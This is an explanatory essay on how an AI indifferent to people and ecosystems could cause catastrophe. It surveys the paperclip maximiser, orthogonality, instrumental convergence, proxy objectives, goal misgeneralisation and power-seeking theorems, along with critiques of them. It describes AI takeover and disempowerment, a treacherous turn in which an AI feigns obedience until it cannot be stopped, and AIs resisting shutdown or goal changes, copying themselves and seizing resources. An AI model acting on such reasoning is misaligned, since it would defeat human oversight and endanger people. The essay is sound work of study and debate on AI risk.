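# How a powerful AI indifferent to people and ecosystems could cause catastrophe

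## What the scenario claims and where it came from

The indifferent-AI scenario is a hypothesis about how advanced artificial intelligence could cause a global catastrophe without malice. In it, a very capable AI, or an economy of AIs, pursues a goal that gives no weight to human welfare or the limits of ecosystems. It takes land, energy and raw materials because they are useful for almost any large project. People and other living things die, or lose their long-term prospects, because they depend on the same land and energy or are in the way.

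Philosophers and AI researchers have worked on versions of this argument since the early 2000s. Some consider the outcome a remote possibility, while others think it is nearly certain if such machines are built with present methods.

### AGI, superintelligence and goals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the work humans can do, at a competitive cost. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every task that matters for getting things done. Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used a similar definition of superintelligence and explained what it leaves out. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it was good at one narrow thing. Nor does a corporation or the scientific community. Each can do things that no individual could, but neither is integrated enough to count as a single intellect.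 (Nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", as Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, pointed out.)

No AI is a superintelligence in this sense as of December 2026. The best public models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, until then one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But the models have uneven abilities and cannot yet do the full range of human work.

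The argument also relies on a distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants because they help it reach a final goal. To make a point about machines, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses filing a tax return as an example of an instrumental goal. Hardly anyone feels an urge to file taxes, but a great many people with very different aims have reason to do it.

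The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, calls an AI goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that produce a specific long-term outcome. The argument needs an AI to "want" things only in this sense, which doesn't require an inner life. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the example of Stockfish, the top chess program, which never goes easy on an opponent out of mercy and finds another plan when one is blocked, all without anything like human desire. An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend and would reject.

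### Indifference and hostility

An indifferent AI gives no weight to human or ecological welfare, which is different from wishing harm. MIRI argues that if an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person standing in the way is an obstacle in the same sense that a wall is. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question. They would rather ask what objective a system pursues, what actions are open to it, and whether people can still intervene.

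An indifferent AI might still kill people on purpose. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview with his publisher, Oxford University Press, Bostrom described an agent whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It might eliminate humans so that they could not switch it off, and it might also use the atoms in their bodies. The first would be deliberate killing as a means to another goal, so the common phrase that humanity would die "as a side effect" fits only the second.

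Unlike a hostile AI, which would give up resources to hurt people, an indifferent AI would give up nothing either to hurt them or to save them. Their fate would depend on whether leaving them alone happened to take fewer resources than harming them.

### The paperclip maximiser

Paperclips appear twice in Bostrom's 2003 paper, first in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies. One item on the list is that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom imagined two machines there and considered both perfectly possible. One has the top goal of serving humanity and no wish to rebel. The other wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and resists any attempt to change that goal.

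The second passage adds that a well-meaning team of programmers makes a serious mistake in designing the machine's goal system, and that the machine then turns first the whole Earth and later growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom nevertheless ended by recommending that superintelligence be developed "with great care, as soon as possible", because it might prevent other disasters, such as a war fought with advanced nanotechnology. That conclusion is surprising given how people have used the example since.

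His book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a more mundane version. An AI that manages a factory has the final goal of maximising paperclip production, and it converts the Earth and then ever more of the universe into paperclips. Bostrom used this as an example of "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI builds an enormous apparatus to serve a goal that looks harmless.

Angela Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reported that Bostrom devised the paperclip example to expose a habit of picturing superintelligent machines as particularly clever human nerds. The choice of object was deliberate. According to the reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), paperclips serve well because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximizer and because they carry no emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

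The AI could understand what its programmers meant without having that as its goal, so it is also a misreading to think the machine must be stupid because it takes an instruction so literally. Bostrom writes in the 2014 book that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", a line the philosopher John Danaher quotes in a commentary for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies). The AI might even use its knowledge of the programmers' intentions to feign obedience until nobody could stop it.

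*Superintelligence 12*, an online reading-group guide to the book, reprints a different objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker. He thought that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and he questioned why a clever robot would want to depose its masters. The paperclip maximiser, however, takes control only because control lets it make more paperclips. Pinker also wrote that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and Bostrom agrees.

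### Can a very intelligent agent have a pointless goal?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. It is his answer to many people's feeling that a truly intelligent machine would see that paperclips are not worth a planet. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which an agent can apply to any end. He allows for some exceptions, since a very simple system may not have room for complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay clever for long. The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but it does not depend on Hume being right. It does not require moral scepticism either. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them feels bound to obey, a machine could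 be superb at planning while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. It means that intelligence does not guarantee benevolence, but it gives no reason to expect that the first superintelligence will have a bad goal. Bostrom noted that it also does not show how hard it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal. In 2012 he added that a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values, but this was an engineering guess that the thesis does not support.

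### How the idea developed

The worry is older than the paperclips. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, once suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to make more computers. (The actual proof required nothing of the kind.)

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro turned such examples into a general claim. He argued that advanced AI systems would show certain "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom credited Omohundro's papers as pioneering but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people file tax returns without having a drive to do so. He instead proposed the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as acquiring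 resources. *Superintelligence* combined this with the orthogonality thesis and an account of how a single AI might gain a decisive lead over everyone else.

The best-known recent statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI. Its conclusion is close to Bostrom's, but it explains the origin of the AI's goal differently. In 2003 Bostrom pictured programmers who choose a goal badly. Soares, in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), says that nobody chooses the goal, because developers grow modern AIs through training, much like organisms, and the result has drives that no one asked for. MIRI even considers the warning to be careful what you wish for premature, because developers are so far from being able to give a superintelligence any particular goal. If that is right, the paperclip story is out of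 date as an account of how a dangerous goal would arise, though it is still a fair illustration of what might follow once a powerful AI has one.

### The steps the argument needs

In his commentary for the IEET, Danaher reconstructs Bostrom's argument from three theses. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over all rivals, high intelligence need not bring benevolence, and almost any final goal gives reason to acquire resources without limit. On this argument, a superintelligence could threaten humans because they are made of useful resources and depend on other resources to live.

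The assumption about a single dominant machine is stronger than the scenario requires, since many competing AIs might do the same damage between them. A more general version has six steps:

1. One or more powerful AIs have goals that leave out human and ecological welfare. Developers might prevent this by learning to instil the goals they intend.
2. Those goals give the AIs reason to acquire resources on a very large scale. A modest or short-term goal might not.
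3. Humans cannot stop them, or choose not to. Monitoring might catch the problem early, and other AIs might help.
4. The AIs expand physically, with mines, power plants, factories and data centres. Shortages of materials or plain engineering difficulty could make this slow enough for people to react.
5. The expansion takes or ruins what people and ecosystems live on. It might instead level off, or move into space before it did fatal damage on Earth.
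6. The AIs have no sufficient motive to spare anyone. Even a slight concern for living things might be enough, if sparing them were cheap.

Any of these steps can fail, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. An experiment in which a model pursues an unintended goal is evidence for the first step but doesn't show whether any AI could run a mine. However, the steps are not independent, because an AI able to build an industrial base without human help would presumably also be hard to shut down.

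Newcomers probably find the claim that humans could not stop such an AI the weakest, because it seems that someone could just switch it off. Bostrom responded to this objection by asking where the off-switch for the Internet is. A capable agent would also foresee an attempt to shut it down and prepare for it.

Bostrom's further reason, given in *Superintelligence*, is what he calls a treacherous turn. He supposes that for years smarter systems prove to be safer. Automated cars crash less, each new AI behaves better in tests, and engineers reasonably infer that the trend will continue. But a misaligned AI that understands its situation would behave well while it is weak and stop once it is strong, because doing so would serve its goals. Bostrom warns that we should therefore expect good test results from safe and dangerous systems alike, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on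 testing alone. It also makes the hypothesis hard to refute by observing good behaviour, which is a reason to look for other kinds of evidence, such as what goes on inside the systems.

People might also see the danger and carry on, because the AIs are profitable or because a rival country would not stop. In that case, the AIs would not need to deceive anyone. A review of the 2025 book in Lawfare judged its central thesis unproven partly on these grounds. The review's open questions include how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

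### Kinds of outcome

"Catastrophe" covers several outcomes here, and they do not all require the same steps.

Extinction, meaning the death of every human being, is the hardest outcome to argue for. People live in many places and under very different conditions, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even an unprecedented global disaster does not automatically reach all of them. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why rescue and adaptation would fail everywhere. One possible explanation is that the AIs keep expanding, so the pressure on survivors never eases.

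Mass death, even of billions, would leave survivors. If they kept enough knowledge and freedom to rebuild, humanity would still have a future despite the appalling losses.

An AI could also ruin ecosystems while humans survive, a separate possibility that writers on AI risk discuss less. An AI that gave some weight to people and none to other species could feed and house a human population in artificial surroundings while forests, fisheries and most wild animals disappeared. Bostrom touched on the issue in his 2003 paper. He thought that all humans and many other sentient creatures should have a significant share in what a superintelligence could provide.

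Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, whether or not people survive. It might come through an AI takeover, in which misaligned AIs gain effectively all power against humans' will. It might also come gradually, as institutions hand over one decision after another to AIs until nobody can take them back. Disempowerment doesn't require physical expansion, and people could still live in material comfort.

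Ecosystems could also outlast people. An AI that killed humans because they might switch it off, and then built its industry mostly in space, would leave wildlife on Earth but no people.

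## How a goal comes to leave out people and ecosystems

Hardly any developer would choose to give an AI a goal that is indifferent to people and ecosystems, but this could happen in two main ways. Developers might train the AI to optimise a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, that omits something important. Or they might reward exactly the right things and still get an AI that pursues something else, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Specifying the objective more carefully would help with the first problem but might not help with the second.

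### Why objectives are incomplete

Most AI research follows what Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the standard model: people fix an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, notes that control theorists, statisticians and economists work in much the same way. The approach suits chess and Go, where the rules contain everything that matters. Outside such games, he thinks, there is very little chance that anyone can state what people want completely and correctly. (This is why, in his telling, the third wish people make to a genie is always to undo the first two.)

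Legal contracts have a similar problem, in that they are routinely incomplete. People make mistakes, thinking through and drafting every clause costs too much, and some terms are too hard to enforce. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions, the formulas that score an AI's behaviour, are incomplete for the same reasons. They conclude that designers should plan for a gap between the AI's objective and human interests instead of treating it as a mere error.

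Designers tend to leave out of a goal what is hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely difficult, so the designers settle for revenue and quality. The health of an ecosystem is probably also hard to measure, so designers are likely to leave it out.

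A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a small model in which an agent can either stay at an instrumental goal or go on to the final goal that people want. Reaching the final goal gives a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being at the instrumental goal, an agent that maximises its average reward will stay there. A charity director paid a small bonus for every day the charity has money in the bank would have a similar reason never to spend it.

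### What happens to the missing variables

An AI that doesn't care about rivers may damage them without aiming to. Russell (2014) explained why in *Of myths and moonshine*. When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If changing a variable outside the objective brings any gain in the variables inside it, the system keeps changing that variable until there is nothing more to gain.

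Russell's best-known example, from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, is an AI with the task of reversing the acidification of the oceans. It finds a catalyst that does this very quickly, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and people suffocate. In one version, those who give the order have already thought about side effects, and they insist on non-toxic by-products and no harm to fish. They just didn't think of the oxygen. (A quarter is actually too little. Air at sea level would then have about as much oxygen as air in Bogotá has now, and millions of people live there. A larger loss would have the effect Russell describes.)

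The word "often" in Russell's claim is important. According to *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, it is not immediately obvious that the missing variables go to extremes. They probably do when the AI pushes its own target to a level that would never occur naturally, such as the largest possible number of widgets. An AI that only had to reach some plausible level might disturb much less. (The post's title is a warning, though, that even holding a quantity steady can be a dangerous goal.)

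### A plant on a river

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell put Russell's point into a mathematical model. In it, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people are better off with more of each. The AI's proxy depends on only J of these attributes, where J < L. A resource constraint links all L attributes, so once resources are fully in use, more of one attribute means less of another. The AI raises the proxy step by step until it is as high as the constraint allows.

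Suppose a plant manager, human or AI, is told only to maximise output. The plant makes one unit of product from each unit of water it draws from a river that carries 10 units a day. A town downstream releases a fixed amount of sewage into the remaining water, so the sewage becomes more concentrated as the plant draws more. Suppose also that damage to the river equals 10 divided by the water left, and welfare equals output minus damage.

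| Water drawn, and output (the proxy) | Water left | Damage to the river | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | −1 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 20 | −10.5 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 100 | −90.1 |

Output rises in every row. Welfare also rises at first, because the plant makes useful things and the river has water to spare. It peaks when the plant draws a little under 7 units. At 9 units the town is no better off than with no plant. The last step adds about 4% to output and does four times as much damage as all the earlier steps combined.

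Someone who had seen only the first three rows would reasonably conclude that more output is good for the town. A manager with the same bad instruction would do almost as well as possible if the pumps could draw no more than 7 units, and would cause harm only after becoming more capable.

### When more optimisation makes things worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state. If a missing attribute were any higher, the AI could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy, and score better, so the state would not be final.

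This might be tolerable if the lowest possible value is not very low. The second theorem therefore gives conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy must eventually bring true utility down to a given level, however bad:

1. The states that are both physically possible and at least as good as any given level form a compact set, which for practical purposes means that they don't stretch off to infinity. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable.
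2. At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. The further it can fall, the worse the outcome that the theorem guarantees.

The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it holds if, for every attribute, the benefit of a further increase shrinks towards zero relative to the resources the increase uses up (they also need two technical assumptions). In the plant example, output can never exceed 10, while the river matters more as it shrinks. With 10 units in the river, losing a little water does a tenth as much harm as the extra output does good, but with 1 unit left it does ten times as much.

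The first condition would fail if output could always make up for water lost from the river. For example, if welfare were output plus the water left, the total would be 10 whatever the manager did, and an instruction that ignored the river would do no harm. The second condition would fail if a weir held back 2 units of water that the manager could not touch. Output would stop at 8, and the town would still be much better off.

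The theorem covers any choice of proxy attributes and any method of optimisation, but it assumes that the AI pushes the proxy to its limit, that more of a proxy attribute always counts for more, and that nobody changes the instruction in the meantime. It describes the long run and doesn't specify how much optimisation is too much. It also doesn't show that anyone would die. Real losses are limited, since a river can lose no more water once it is dry, so the danger depends on whether people could survive the greatest possible loss. They could not survive a total loss of food, fresh water or breathable air.

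The assumption that nobody intervenes is the easiest to dispute, because people often revise objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the AI wastes nothing and people regularly reset the proxy to whichever attributes matter most at that moment, each small round of optimisation leaves people better off. At the plant, people would reward output until about 3 units of water remained and then tell the manager to stop.

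But someone has to look at the river before it is dry. The guarantee requires an AI that does not change the world too fast for people to react, and that does not hinder them from changing its objective. A superintelligence might well break both conditions. (The same paper also considers an AI that leaves every unmentioned attribute as it found it, which is the idea behind impact penalties.)

### Objectives learned from people

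Developers of language models do not usually write a formula for what they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a model to predict their choices and use its predictions as the reward. An objective learned this way might omit less than a handwritten one.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, virtually any fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable AI to catastrophe, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The paper calls such objectives consequentialist. The alternative is to score the actions themselves, as when an AI learns to imitate what people do.

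Marklund and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of two other outcomes. In the first, a robot with random, untrained controls falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot maximises a random score by rearranging the world into whatever scores highest, and the result might look nothing like the world people know. An AI with little skill is therefore safe even with a bad objective, and one with the right amount of skill can be valuable, like the manager with feeble pumps.

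The proof makes the strong assumptions that the AI knows how its environment works and finds the best possible policy for its objective, and that the designers choose that objective without knowing which loopholes the environment contains. No real system optimises this perfectly. The theorem also doesn't cover designers who can see the AI's plan and patch the objective before it acts.

Developers could instead score an AI's actions, but an outcome-based objective can reward it for curing cancer even though nobody knows how to do it. Marklund and colleagues point out that the great promise of superintelligence depends on rewarding results like this, so developers will have a strong reason to keep using outcome-based objectives.

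### Goals that nobody wrote

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI pursues whatever objective its developers gave it, but real systems may not. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, considers it a damaging misconception to treat reward as specifying a goal. During training, an algorithm makes a huge number of small changes to a network's internal connections, and the reward affects which changes it makes and how large they are. "Reward chisels circuits into the AI", as Turner puts it. The resulting system scored well in training, but it might pursue the reward, the thing the reward was meant to measure, or something that was merely correlated with both.

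The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps its way to a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the far right anyway. It could still jump over obstacles well, and the reward was correct, since the agent had received it only for reaching the coin.

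The same could happen to the plant manager. Suppose its developers train it in a simulator and reward it for welfare, measured as output minus damage, so their objective omits nothing. But the simulated river is so large that the plant cannot noticeably harm it. A manager that cares only about output earns almost the same reward as one that also cares about the river, so the developers cannot tell which they have. They find out when they put it in charge of a plant on a smaller river, which the plant can noticeably harm.

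If the manager has learned to maximise output, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies just as it would if someone had written that goal down. But the manager may not have learned to maximise any single quantity. A system with a loose collection of habits and concerns could behave badly in many ways, and theorems about optimisers would not predict how.

Predicting what a learned goal would leave out is also hard. In a CNN interview (2023), Russell said that nobody knew whether large language models had acquired internal goals, or what those goals might be. Because the models learn to imitate text by people who had purposes, he thought they would naturally end up with similar kinds of goals. This is partly good news, because human purposes include looking after other people and, less reliably, ecosystems.

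### Would an AI that understands people leave them out?

Critics have a much better objection now that language models exist, which is that nobody needs to spell these things out any more. A current model asked to plan for maximum output at the plant will probably mention the fish and the town downstream without prompting, because it learned about them from an enormous amount of human writing. A modern AI can fill the gaps in its instructions as a sensible employee would, while the genie stories date from a time when a programmer would have had to define all of this by hand. Developers can even turn this understanding into the objective, by having a model score behaviour against a written set of principles.

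Critics made versions of this objection before such models existed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that any program smart enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals would understand the problems it was causing people. When *Human Compatible* came out in 2019, David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute struggled to see any intelligence in a machine that would suffocate humanity to fix the oceans. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgement. Language models have largely proved these critics right about what an AI can understand.

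But an AI can understand a value without pursuing it, like the paperclip maximiser that knows what its programmers meant. Russell gave Brooks much the same answer in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that the machine may be well aware of the problems it causes but have no reason, given its goal, to count them as problems. Accurate beliefs about what people value are useful to an AI with almost any goal, if only because they help it predict what people will do.

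Making the model's understanding part of the objective only partly solves this problem. The scorer may judge familiar situations well, but a very capable AI would search for whatever outcome scored highest, including strange ones that the scorer misjudges. Marklund and colleagues say their results also cover rewards based on human feedback or a written constitution. Even a small error can lead to a bad outcome, just as a small bonus keeps the charity's director from spending anything.

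Russell's reply answers Brooks, but it is less decisive about language models. It shows that an AI could understand human values and disregard them, as con artists do, but not that training will usually produce such an AI. A language model learns what people value, and the habit of acting on it, largely from the same text and feedback, so it may well acquire both together. Learning by imitation also scores actions, so the theorem of Marklund and colleagues doesn't cover it.

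Turner describes another design, in which the AI estimates how a person would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. He thinks errors in these predictions would almost certainly not add up to behaviour directed against human interests, because the AI is not pursuing a long-term reward. This is only an intuition, but it suggests that a good understanding of people is safer in some kinds of AI than in others.

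Much therefore depends on how heavily developers reward outcomes. Suppose they take a language model that knows and cares about rivers and train it on thousands of long tasks that reward only output. The model would keep its knowledge of rivers because that knowledge is useful for running an industrial plant, but acting on its concern for them would sometimes reduce its reward, so training could gradually erode that concern. Experiments on language models are needed to find out how often this happens in practice.

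## Why most goals would lead an AI to acquire resources

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI that cares only about chess would do more than play chess, and that it could do a great deal of harm even though its goal is harmless. In a talk on the same subject, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he predicted that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

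A chess-playing robot can't win games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep itself running. More computing power would let it examine more moves, and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that money would buy it chess books and tutors. Copies of the robot could keep playing if someone destroyed the original, especially if they were far apart. The original would still protect itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to chess than of anyone else's. Most of this reasoning also applies to goals other than chess.

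### Instrumental convergence and infrastructure profusion

Bostrom lists five convergent instrumental goals: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He argues that achieving any of them would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, and infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A paperclip maximiser, for example, has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if it came to dislike them.

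Even a goal that sounds purely abstract can call for resources, because computers are physical. Suppose an AI wants only to calculate the digits of pi. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, quotes Bostrom's claim that such an AI would often have reason "to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources" and to eliminate potential threats. Pi has no last digit, so another data centre would always be useful. This is a clear case of infrastructure profusion, in which the AI turns the planet into a computer to calculate pi far beyond the few dozen digits anyone needs.

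### Useful things that nobody pursues

Bostrom infers that agents will pursue resources from the claim that resources would be useful to them, and critics have concentrated on this step. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't going to try to become one, because it would take too much of his time and he would probably fail. He also imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would only delay the delivery.

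In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Most people want money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He adds that arguments for catastrophe, such as Joe Carlsmith's, must show that AIs will seek so much power that humanity permanently loses control, which is a much stronger claim than that they will seek some power.

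The bank example is less reassuring about an indifferent AI, because Thorstad leaves the bank alone out of concern for other people, which the AI in this scenario lacks. Gallow's billionaire example is a better objection, because even an agent with no scruples has to consider what it would give up to acquire resources and the chance that it would fail.

### A small decision tree

Researchers have tried to replace such examples with proofs, and a toy case shows the idea behind most of these proofs. Suppose an AI runs an empty factory. It can let itself be shut down, which leaves the factory closed, or it can stay on and make either steel or glass. Nobody knows which outcome it prefers, so we treat all six possible rankings of the three outcomes as equally likely.

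| Best outcome | Second | Worst | Best choice for this goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Steel | Glass | Accept shutdown |
| Closed | Glass | Steel | Accept shutdown |
| Steel | Closed | Glass | Stay on |
| Steel | Glass | Closed | Stay on |
| Glass | Closed | Steel | Stay on |
| Glass | Steel | Closed | Stay on |

Staying on is best for four of the six goals. Shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leads to two, so the AI's preferred outcome is more likely to require staying on, even if the AI has no fear of death. If the factory could make nine products, staying on would be best for nine goals in ten.

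In the same example, power can be measured as the average score an AI can get across the six goals, where the best outcome scores 1, the second 0.5 and the worst 0. An AI that accepts shutdown averages 0.5. One that stays on gets 1 for four of the goals and 0.5 for the other two, an average of about 0.83.

But this example assumes that the AI loses nothing by staying on. Suppose instead that it has to fight to stay on, and that fighting reduces the value it gets by 0.6, whatever happens afterwards. An AI that ranks steel first and closure second would now get 0.4 by fighting and 0.5 by giving in. Fighting is still the better choice only under the two goals that rank closure last, so most goals would now lead the AI to accept shutdown instead of resisting it.

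### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) proves general results of this kind for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. (Alex Turner, the lead author, later argued that reward does not specify an AI's goal.) A Markov decision process has a set of states and a set of actions. The probability of moving to each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. A reward function R gives every state a number. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more total discounted reward.

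Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most total reward that an agent starting in s could obtain, and the average is over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot control that reward. The fraction in front stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3.

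The proof relies on symmetry. In the factory, take any goal that favours shutdown and swap the scores of "closed" and "steel". The new goal favours staying on. Each goal that favours shutdown can therefore be matched with a different goal that favours staying on, and the goals that rank glass first add to the number that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues show that this works whenever the options that follow one action contain a copy of the options that follow another, meaning that you can relabel states to turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. The theorem also requires that the agent cannot reach those states by some other route. Under these conditions, for any set of rewards, at least as many of the ways to shuffle them among the states favour the action with more options as favour the other.

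Exact copies are rare in realistic environments, so a further theorem covers agents that care only about their average reward in the long run, and compares only the places where an agent can end up. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In one Pac-Man position, for example, going left means death, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible futures. A follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the bound from at least half of the shuffled versions to at least three-quarters in a simple environment. The paper also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best for Pac-Man to die at once.

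These theorems are not about physical resources such as mines or power stations. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents that discount the future very little will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also caution that real trained systems are rarely optimal, and they show that seeking power is not optimal by definition. In one of their examples, the state with more power is a detour, and going there is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

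*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that does deal with resources. In this model, an agent divides its resources among the regions of a universe and tries to maximise the sum of the regions' values. If the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, can extract more resources there than it spends, and can use the surplus to do better elsewhere, then every optimal plan exploits that region. Even if the agent does care about the region, it will still exploit it whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

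Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising. He writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He adds that designers could give the region where humans live a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the model to show that AIs in general are dangerous. But the model applies to an indifferent AI, which gives the human region no weight, so the question is again whether developers would build such an AI.

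### Possible goals and trained goals

Thorstad's main objection to Turner and colleagues is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. Most ways of shuffling his values among those four outcomes would make one of the crimes his top choice. But he isn't at all likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Training doesn't assign an AI's goals at random either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

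The counting also depends on what counts as a separate state. In a thought experiment that Thorstad calls Dreamland, designers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of connected states that the AI can never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in, so designers could remove the danger by telling AIs about Dreamland. If that seems too easy, it is probably because a clever AI would see all the states in Dreamland as much the same. But in that case, the number of states was never much evidence about whether an AI would avoid shutdown.

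The factory example has the same weakness. If the AI could choose to close on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and we counted these as three outcomes, staying on would be best for only two goals in five.

One reply is that Dreamland also needs electricity, so an AI that wanted to count sheep forever would have reason to secure its power supply and to stop anyone from switching off the computer. This reply relies on Omohundro's original point that energy and computers are useful for nearly everything. That point is probably a better basis for the argument than the theorems, which count states.

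Thorstad also doubts that training would produce goals bad enough to cause catastrophe. An AI that liked green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. He asked GPT-4o, which he considered far from the best model available, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. But long training that rewarded only results might erode such scruples, as it might for the language model that cares about rivers.

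### Gallow's three weak biases

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent AI's desires are random, and still finds little convergence in the actions those desires would favour. He proves that in any one-off choice between two actions with different expected consequences, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer to continue calculating rather than stop to seize power.

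Gallow does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to preserve her own desires, and to make choices that allow more choices later. The third bias matches the factory example. In Gallow's version, each day for many days, Sia can either take that day's prize and end the game or wait for a different prize the next day. She will very probably wait on the first day, since only one of the many prizes requires her to stop then.

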